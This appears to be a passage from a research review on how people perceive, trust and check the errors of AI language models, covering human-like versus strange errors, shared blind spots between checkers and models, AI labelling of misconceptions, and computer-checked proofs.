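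Over-adopting did little harm in this setting. A participant who gave every problem to the AI would get 13.2 of the 20 right on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice of when to use the AI and 10.1 for people alone. Participants might have taken more care if over-adopting had lowered their scores more.

The finding that the black box improved decisions also needs replicating. In an earlier, larger sample (150 and 159 participants), over-adoption fell but the share making the best choice did not rise. Many of those participants had misjudged which problems were harder for people, so for the second sample Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems as grade school or high school level. The black box also made people less confident in the AI generally, although this didn't account for the whole effect. Above all, the experiment varied how human the AI seemed but kept its pattern of errors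 the same, so it can't show how people respond to human-like errors.

### Equally useless answers

Dreyfuss and Raux varied the errors in a study of Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have already checked, so when it errs, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question. For example, one parent asked which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install a car seat and one about brands of baby food would both be useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

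The researchers found five pairs of real errors like these. Parents rated the two answers in each pair equally useless, but thought a reasonable person was much more likely to misunderstand the question in one way than the other.

In the main experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were more human-like for 451 participants and less human-like for the other 454. Both groups lost confidence, but the drop in expected accuracy was 80% larger and the drop in trust 75% larger after the less human-like errors. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who saw the more human-like errors and 39% of those who saw the less human-like ones. Only about 15 people in the first group and 6 in the second used the chatbot in the next three weeks.

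Both groups judged the same chatbot, so the gap in trust can't reflect a difference in accuracy. The stranger errors could still have been informative about Dewey's accuracy, since its job is to match similar questions and baby food is a poor match for car seats. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that they weren't, because Dewey measures similarity in its own way and always gives the answer with the highest score. This argument is less convincing than their evidence from mathematics, where they measured ChatGPT's success at every level of difficulty. They didn't test whether chatbots that make stranger errors are also less accurate overall.

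The result suggests that, in the problem about fertilising a field, people would probably lose less trust in a model that gave the students' usual wrong answer of 24 hours than in one that answered 5. If so, they would forgive the human-like error whether or not the model was generally good at mathematics.

### Errors on simple and complex diagrams

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected people to rely less on an AI tool after errors on easy tasks. In their experiment, 577 US adults watched a tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

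Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. If their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, they paid that price and wrote the instructions themselves. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them fell slightly more after errors on simple diagrams. People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

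The bids responded only weakly to the tool's accuracy. A participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and who cared only about the average payoff, would bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. The real bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20, perhaps because people doubted their own ability to write the instructions. Such a weak response to accuracy would make an effect of difficulty hard to detect. The results don't rule out a difference of about 3 cents, which is how much two additional errors lowered bids.

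The experiment is also a poor test of the ability model, because participants who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones. With the teacher's numbers, a student who fails an easy task and passes a hard one has a 43% chance of being able, compared with 41% for a student who does the reverse. In the Rasch model, a standard model for scoring tests, both students get the same ability estimate, because when everyone attempts the same tasks, the estimate depends only on how many they get right. A person who projected fully might therefore have bid about the same in both cases.

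Anthis and colleagues had a different reason for their prediction. They thought errors on easy tasks would make the tool seem unpredictable, and people would pay less for an unpredictable tool. Their results count against this, at least for a pattern as simple as this one.

To explain the results, Anthis and colleagues distinguish alignment, which means that an error pattern matches people's expectations, from clarity, which means that people can identify the pattern with confidence. People need few examples to learn a pattern that matches their expectations. They can also learn an unexpected pattern if it is obvious or they have enough experience. For example, a calculator is unlike a person, since it never makes arithmetic mistakes and can't hold a conversation, but everyone knows what it can do. In this experiment, both patterns depended on how complex the diagrams were, so both were probably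 easy to notice. The researchers propose testing errors that depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, and telling some participants about the pattern.

This distinction changes what a catalogue of student misconceptions would need to provide. A teacher who has watched many pupils subtract the smaller digit from the larger will expect that error and spot it quickly. But an overseer could predict a model's errors from any mal-rule stated exactly, even one no pupil has ever followed. Kelly and colleagues found errors where a model repeatedly failed one variation of a problem and solved the other three. Neither experience with pupils nor knowledge of exact mal-rules helps with these errors unless someone can say what sets that variation apart.

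### What one answer suggests about others

People don't generalise from every answer a language model gives. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them how it had answered another question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all.

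The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 responses, which they used to train a small language model to predict when people would revise an estimate. For instance, a wrong answer to a chemistry question was likely to affect beliefs about a question on metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy didn't affect beliefs about arithmetic. Over a random sample of pairs, the model predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

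These generalisations can make a more capable model less accurate in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, two models can do arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user gives the first model only arithmetic problems, and it answers them all correctly. The user assumes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of problem. If these are equally common, it gets a third of them wrong, though it also solves twice as many problems as the first model.

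Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, using their predictions of people's beliefs. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if people used a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong, but worst if they used it only when they were at least 99% sure. The models differed little at the 99% level, where the score depends almost entirely on how likely people thought a model was to be right on the questions it missed. People gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance on those questions, and gave Alpaca, a much weaker model with the best score at this level, roughly 61%. More importantly, people were overconfident in every model on the questions it missed.

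A smaller experiment compared predictions about models with predictions about people, using only high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles with three objects. Participants' predictions were more accurate for people. Their attitudes to AI can't explain the difference, because they knew that some answers came from AI systems and others from people, but not which. This is the most direct evidence here that people find human patterns of success and failure easier to predict than those of models, although the human answers came from only 15 test-takers and the models are now old.

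### Experiments with newer models

Later experiments have found projection in other areas, though they don't repeat the mathematics test with a current model. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in decisions about risk, waiting for money and sharing it. In every decision, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Each person's predictions also leaned towards their own choices. Participants with more experience of AI were no more accurate, so ordinary use may not be enough to correct projection. These decisions had no right answers, so the experiment concerns preferences rather than mistakes.

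Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied trust over repeated conversations. They wrote 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. A separate group of students got only 47% right, so the wrong answer was typically one that about half of people would choose on their own. Participants answered the questions, discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, and then answered those five again.

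When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues count the two models as equally persuasive. In another of their experiments, with feedback, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

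Jones and colleagues' results show that people can go on trusting a model that is always wrong if its errors are plausible and nobody tells them the right answer. Overseers often lack the right answer too, because people most need a model's answers when they can't easily find the right ones themselves. However, the wrong answers in the study weren't spontaneous errors, and the study didn't compare plausible errors with strange ones.

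### Errors that people can predict and errors that they forgive

Two papers give reasons to want AI systems to fail as people do. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that systems that fail unpredictably are hard to fit into human social networks, and that one remedy is to reproduce the mental processes behind human behaviour. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if people can't tell where it is reliable. If a model overused proportionality exactly as students do, a teacher would already know which of its answers to check most carefully.

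That benefit depends on which problems the model gets wrong, whereas the parents' forgiveness depended on what the errors looked like. The multiple-choice comparisons suggest that some models often choose the wrong answer most common among students but get different questions wrong than students do. Such a model is particularly easy to misjudge because each error looks like an understandable slip or a familiar misconception, which encourages the overseer to trust the model on problems that a student who made that error would get right.

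Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is irrational. Experience with people may be the best guide available to someone who knows almost nothing about a system. Its usefulness depends on how closely human difficulty tracks the system's difficulty. It was useless for ChatGPT 3.5 on the TIMSS problems, but for the models that Li and colleagues tested on SAT questions, the correlation was 0.39, so an overseer who projected would have done better than one who ignored human difficulty.

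None of these experiments separates the two kinds of resemblance in mathematics. Researchers could do so by showing overseers several models with the same accuracy. The models would vary independently in whether their wrong answers are typical of students or strange, and in whether they fail on the same problems as students or on different ones. The overseers would then predict which new problems each model would miss and decide when to rely on it. If typical wrong answers increased reliance without improving the predictions, the extra reliance would be unjustified.

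Human-like errors have another drawback when the overseer is prone to them too. Anthis and colleagues point out that a tool with the same knowledge as its user adds little to what the user could do alone. Similarly, an overseer who would make every error a model makes adds little by checking it, because the overseer's own answers will match the model's whenever the model is wrong.

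## Finding and labelling errors in model reasoning

Checking a model's reasoning is worthwhile only if the checker catches errors that the model makes. How many get through depends on two probabilities:

P(an error survives) = P(the model errs) × P(the checker misses it, given that the model erred)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 5% of its answers wrong and a checker misses 20% of those errors. Then 1% of all answers are both wrong and undetected. If the checker shares a misconception with the model and so misses 60% of its errors, that share rises to 3%. To estimate how many errors will go undetected, we therefore need the checker's miss rate on this particular model's errors, not just a measure of its general skill.

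### Shared blind spots

A bathroom floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, and each tile is a square with 6-inch sides. A solver who overuses proportionality might reason that a tile with half-foot sides covers half a square foot, so the 200 tiles cover 100 square feet. But each tile covers a quarter of a square foot, so the floor is 50 square feet. A checker with the same misconception will confirm that half of 200 is 100 and approve the answer.

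Adding a second checker with the same misconception doesn't help much. Suppose half of the model's errors come from the shared misconception. Each checker misses all of those and 20% of the rest, which gives the 60% miss rate above. Two such checkers still miss 52% of the errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2), so 2.6% of answers are wrong and undetected. If the two checkers each missed 20% of all errors independently, that would fall to 0.2%.

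Checking also fails when people and an AI system find the same cases hard. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each worker made a prediction for each of 40 more, then chose between it and an AI system's. Alone, the workers were right 65% of the time and the system 75%. Half of the workers also saw the system's confidence in each case.

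Those workers relied on the system more when its confidence was above 80%, as the researchers had hoped, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate. The workers already mostly agreed with the system when it was confident. Their own predictions were no better than the system's when it was unsure, so rejecting its advice did not improve their accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they didn't vary how much the two sets of errors overlapped. Some incomes are also hard for anyone to predict from a few facts, so the workers and the system may not have shared a wrong idea. Even so, a checker who tends to make the same errors as the system is least useful on the cases the system is most likely to get wrong.

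*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on AI feedback in statistics courses, cites a finding closer to a shared misconception. Students find it harder to notice wrong feedback when it tells them their own wrong answer is right.

AI checkers can also miss the same errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired after a checking system called OSVerify found a major error. Three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, both OpenAI products, found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it. OSVerify runs on leading models, so a different checking procedure may be enough to expose what ordinary reviews miss. One proof can't show how often this happens, or whether the reviews failed because they came from the same company's models.

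### Which errors people miss

Some errors are hard to notice even for a checker who doesn't share them. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 US online workers one image of a social situation with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had planted one of three errors:

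- **Omission:** a step that the verdict depends on is missing.
- **Contradiction:** one step conflicts with another.
- **Hallucination:** a detail appears in neither the image nor the description.

The workers then said whether the reasoning contained an error. The table gives the share who said yes, overall and according to whether the model's verdict matched the one in the data set:

| Reasoning | All workers | Verdict matched | Verdict didn't match |
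|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Many workers missed an omission and also agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the model. Park and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how often this happened with each type of error. In their main text, the rates are 27.5% for omissions, 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations. In their appendix, they are 35% to 42% for omissions and 9% to 14% for the other two. The rate for omissions is much higher in both, so omissions' top ranking is more reliable than either set of figures.

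The workers also seem to have judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion, since they reported fewer errors of every kind when the verdict matched. A reader who judged mathematics this way would accept most of the students' faulty proofs about 7/17, because the students were trying to prove something true.

Moral judgements differ from mathematics in ways that could affect these results. They have no agreed answer, and a reader may think a missing step was too obvious to write down. But omissions are hard to judge in mathematics too. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs, and confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had flagged a missing case that the statement being proved didn't require. A checker can find a contradiction by comparing parts of the written proof, but has to know what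 the proof needs to recognise a harmful omission.

Park and colleagues asked six AI models the same question, and omissions were again the hardest errors to detect. The models found 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. The researchers also repeated the check five times on 50 pieces of reasoning with each kind of error. An average attempt caught 28.4% of the omissions. Five independent attempts would together have caught about 81% of them, but the actual attempts caught only 42%. Repeating the check with the same model is therefore a poor substitute for using a checker that misses different errors.

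Changing the instructions worked much better. The AI checker found 31% of the omissions when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, and 79% when given definitions of the three kinds of error. It wrongly flagged 20% of the sound reasoning in both cases. Adding an instruction to look for missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the checker then flagged half of the sound reasoning.

This is a good argument for giving AI checkers a list of known errors, perhaps including student misconceptions, without singling one out. However, the list in this experiment matched the planted errors exactly. A real list will leave out some of the errors a model makes, and a checker that focuses on the list might miss more of those.

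### People checking mathematics written by AI

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 125 undergraduates could check solutions to school word problems. Each student saw ten solutions. One was correct, and the other nine each contained a different kind of planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a confused formula. The students decided whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

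Students who read the solutions as ordinary text judged 73.5% of them correctly and located the wrong step 66.1% of the time. Another group, who saw the same steps as a diagram with arrows between them, scored 85.6% and 85.2% respectively. Two other interactive layouts produced results in between. The students had all taken mathematics beyond high school, so they presumably knew the methods in these problems. Many of their mistakes probably came from losing track of the steps rather than from misconceptions.

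Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all ten would have judged 90% correctly, more than any group did. The scores for locating the error are therefore more informative. The experiment also provides little evidence of how often students reject correct solutions, because each student saw only one.

Planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, warns that planting errors can produce ones that wouldn't arise in practice. The models' developers instead built a test from corrections mathematicians made to their own papers.

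In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), nineteen undergraduates judged unaltered model answers to competition-style problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the problem and the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which is too small to show that the working misled them. The working didn't noticeably help them either, perhaps because they could already check many of the answers themselves.

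Zhu and colleagues then used AI models as raters on a much larger scale. The raters generally found it harder to recognise wrong answers from stronger models, especially on mathematics. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes wrong explanations more fluent and convincing. Another likely reason is that stronger models no longer make the obvious mistakes, so a higher share of their mistakes are subtle. Comparing models only on problems they all got wrong would help distinguish between these two reasons.

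Rewriting the working in a simpler or more structured style didn't reliably help the raters. They did better when another model first compared the answer with several alternatives and marked where they disagreed. This method works only if some of the alternatives are free of the error. If they all gave the bathroom an area of 100 square feet, there would be no disagreement to mark.

General warnings about model errors may not help people much. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment in which final-year high school students solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Reading a short text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails didn't reduce this rate, and students can't learn from such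 a text which suggestion to doubt.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses AI-written proofs of research problems from a project in which two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. The paper excludes one especially error-prone system and every proof on which the referees disagreed. Of the remaining 16 proofs, 13 contained a total of 24 distinct errors. These proofs can't show how often experts miss errors, because the paper excludes the cases where one referee may have noticed something that another missed.

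Expert review sometimes misses errors. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven papers released by OpenAI. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after the corrections. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August and likewise found no confirmed substantive error remaining in a main result.

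These experiments don't compare human-like errors with strange ones. The errors in Dreyfuss and Raux's study of parents did differ in that way, but everyone could see that the answers were useless, so the study measured trust rather than detection. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) varied whether computer science students were told their tutor was human or AI, not the type of error. The students usually excused mistakes in both cases. One said that "AI doesn't remember a lot", and another said, "We humans make mistakes."

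Zhou and colleagues' method could be used to test directly whether common student errors are easier or harder to find than arbitrary ones. Researchers could plant either kind of error at the same step of the same solution. In the tile problem, the student error might be that each tile covers half a square foot, and the arbitrary error that it covers a third. Experienced teachers might find the student error more easily, while students with the same misconception might accept it, so researchers would first need to test the checkers' own knowledge.

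### Whether diagnostic labels can be trusted

A checker who finds a wrong step may want to label it as a misconception or a slip, to judge whether the error is likely to recur. If AI systems assign these labels, as they would have to for a large set of errors, someone needs to check the labels too.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from different companies on 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions. In each excerpt, the student gave a wrong or incomplete response, and the models had to choose a reason for it. The options included uncertainty, choosing the wrong operation, a conceptual gap (a wrong mathematical idea) and a procedural slip (the right method carried out wrongly). The models could also answer that the excerpt didn't contain enough information.

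Two researchers independently labelled the same excerpts, then discussed the 29 on which they disagreed and settled on final labels. The three models agreed only moderately with those labels (kappas of 0.52 to 0.60) but much more with one another (0.76 to 0.78). Their majority vote had a kappa of 0.57 with the final labels, no better than the best single model.

The models agreed with each other partly because they all assigned "conceptual gap" too often. They gave this label in 61% of their judgements of procedural slips and in 35% of their judgements of excerpts that the researchers thought were impossible to diagnose. All three models diagnosed a conceptual gap in a student who said that 6 divided by 2 is 3, began another division, and then became inaudible.

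The 61% comes from only six slips, each judged by three models. The researchers' initial agreement was only 0.59, so their final labels aren't a perfect standard either. The instructions may have contributed to the bias, because the models had to consider "conceptual gap" before "procedural slip" and choose the first category that fitted. A model that treats almost any mistake as a possible conceptual gap would then rarely reach "procedural slip".

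These were students' errors, but the same bias would be a serious problem in classifying models' errors, because the results would include many misconceptions whether or not the models had any. Comparing several AI labellers wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would agree. A sample labelled independently by people would be a better check, especially if it included plenty of known slips and cases with too little evidence for a diagnosis.

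### What kinds of error models make

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, classified models' errors by hand. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, the 5,000 problems in a widely used set of competition-style mathematics, and analysed 583 that it got wrong. They sorted the errors into 21 classes within five broad categories:

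| Category | Errors | Most common class |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and reasoning | 230 | Misapplying a theorem, for example when its conditions don't hold (77) |
| Reading the problem | 185 | Misreading a figure, table or graph (69) |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 | Calculating wrongly (61) |
| Other | 52 | Copying the wrong value into the final answer (37) |
| Concept knowledge | 32 | Misremembering a theorem or formula (19) |

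The total exceeds 583 because some problems fell into more than one class.

If misconceptions belonged only under concept knowledge, a scheme based on them would cover about one in twenty of these problems. The bias that Cohn and colleagues found would then be especially damaging. If an AI labeller recognised all 32 problems with concept knowledge errors but also gave that label to a third of the other 551, about 184 of its 216 concept knowledge labels would be wrong.

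However, some misconceptions probably belong in other categories. Overusing proportionality means applying a correct method when its conditions don't hold, which matches the largest class in the logic category. The students who matched the numerators and denominators in the problem about 7/17 made the same sort of mistake. Errors in algebra could also come from a stable mal-rule. Yoshida and colleagues' categories, like the categories for errors in proofs, describe what went wrong in the working, and one description can fit several causes.

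Yoshida and colleagues analysed one answer to each problem, so their data can't show which errors were stable. A misconception-based scheme would need a separate stage to find this out. The checker would first record the wrong step in neutral terms, such as "used the theorem without checking that x is positive", and leave the cause undecided until tests on new problems showed whether the error was stable. The wrong step also might not be an honest mistake.

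### Whether labels improve later answers

Yoshida and colleagues used their classification to write a prompt with five reminders, such as to extract every condition from the problem and to check the conditions of any theorem. They compared it with three simpler prompts on 4,300 of the same 5,000 problems. The table shows the average number of wrong answers over ten runs:

| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-2-27B |
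|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 1,110.9 | 691.7 | 2,058.1 |
| "Pay particular attention" | 1,104.8 | 596.2 | 2,067.7 |
| Two broad reminders about logic and reading | 1,102.0 | 473.8 | 2,067.0 |
| Five detailed reminders | 1,078.5 | 442.5 | 2,021.6 |

The detailed reminders reduced wrong answers by about 3% for Llama, 36% for Qwen and 2% for Gemma. Most of Qwen's improvement didn't require the detailed classification, since the two broad reminders achieved 87% of it. For Llama and Gemma, only the detailed reminders made a clear difference, and it was small.

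Some of the gains may not reflect better mathematics. In their error analysis, Yoshida and colleagues excluded answers that were equivalent to the official one but written differently, such as 1 − √2 instead of −√2 + 1. When they compared prompts, however, they counted an answer as right only if it matched the official one exactly. This probably helps explain why Llama had about 1,111 wrong answers in the comparison but only 583 in the error analysis. A prompt could therefore raise a model's score by leading it to write answers in the expected form, without improving its reasoning.

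The researchers also didn't classify the errors that remained. If the reminders worked as intended, the kinds of errors they cover should have become rarer, while calculation errors, which they don't cover, should have stayed about as common. Without that comparison, the results show that a detailed prompt can help slightly, but not that it helped by preventing the errors the reminders cover.

### Computer-checked proofs

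A computer can check the steps of some mathematical proofs. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the axioms and earlier steps. People don't need to check the steps themselves, so it doesn't matter whether they share the model's misconceptions about them.

The false proof about primes would fail such a check, because no rule of logic allows its incorrect negation.

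People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone writes that n² + n + 41 is prime for *some* positive n, instead of every positive n, the program will accept n = 1 as a proof. The proof is correct, but it proves a different claim. Also, if a statement's assumptions contradict each other, a valid proof can reach any conclusion.

Such mistakes happen even when experts write the statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into formal statements and reviewed them by hand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes that the reviewers had missed in 11 of the translations. For another seven theorems, the models found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers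 reviewed these findings and corrected the mistakes before releasing the statements.

FormalConjectures, a larger public collection, contained 3,604 formal statements in October 2026. By then it had accepted 511 corrections to statements that didn't express the intended mathematics. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that people work through the argument themselves as well as using formal checks, which gives them another chance to notice that a statement is wrong.

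The need to check the statement also limits the use of formal proof for ordinary problems, where a model's error often comes before the first calculation. In one of Yoshida and colleagues' examples, a friend has at least 200 eggs, and packing them in either boxes of 12 or boxes of 13 leaves one over. The task is to find the smallest possible number of eggs. Llama correctly worked out that the number must be one more than a multiple of 156, but answered 157 instead of 313 because it ignored the minimum of 200.

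If the model also left that condition out of a formal version of the problem, the program would accept a proof that the answer is 157. Someone would have to compare the formal version with the original question to notice the omission. In Park and colleagues' experiment, both people and models missed omissions more often than any other kind of error.
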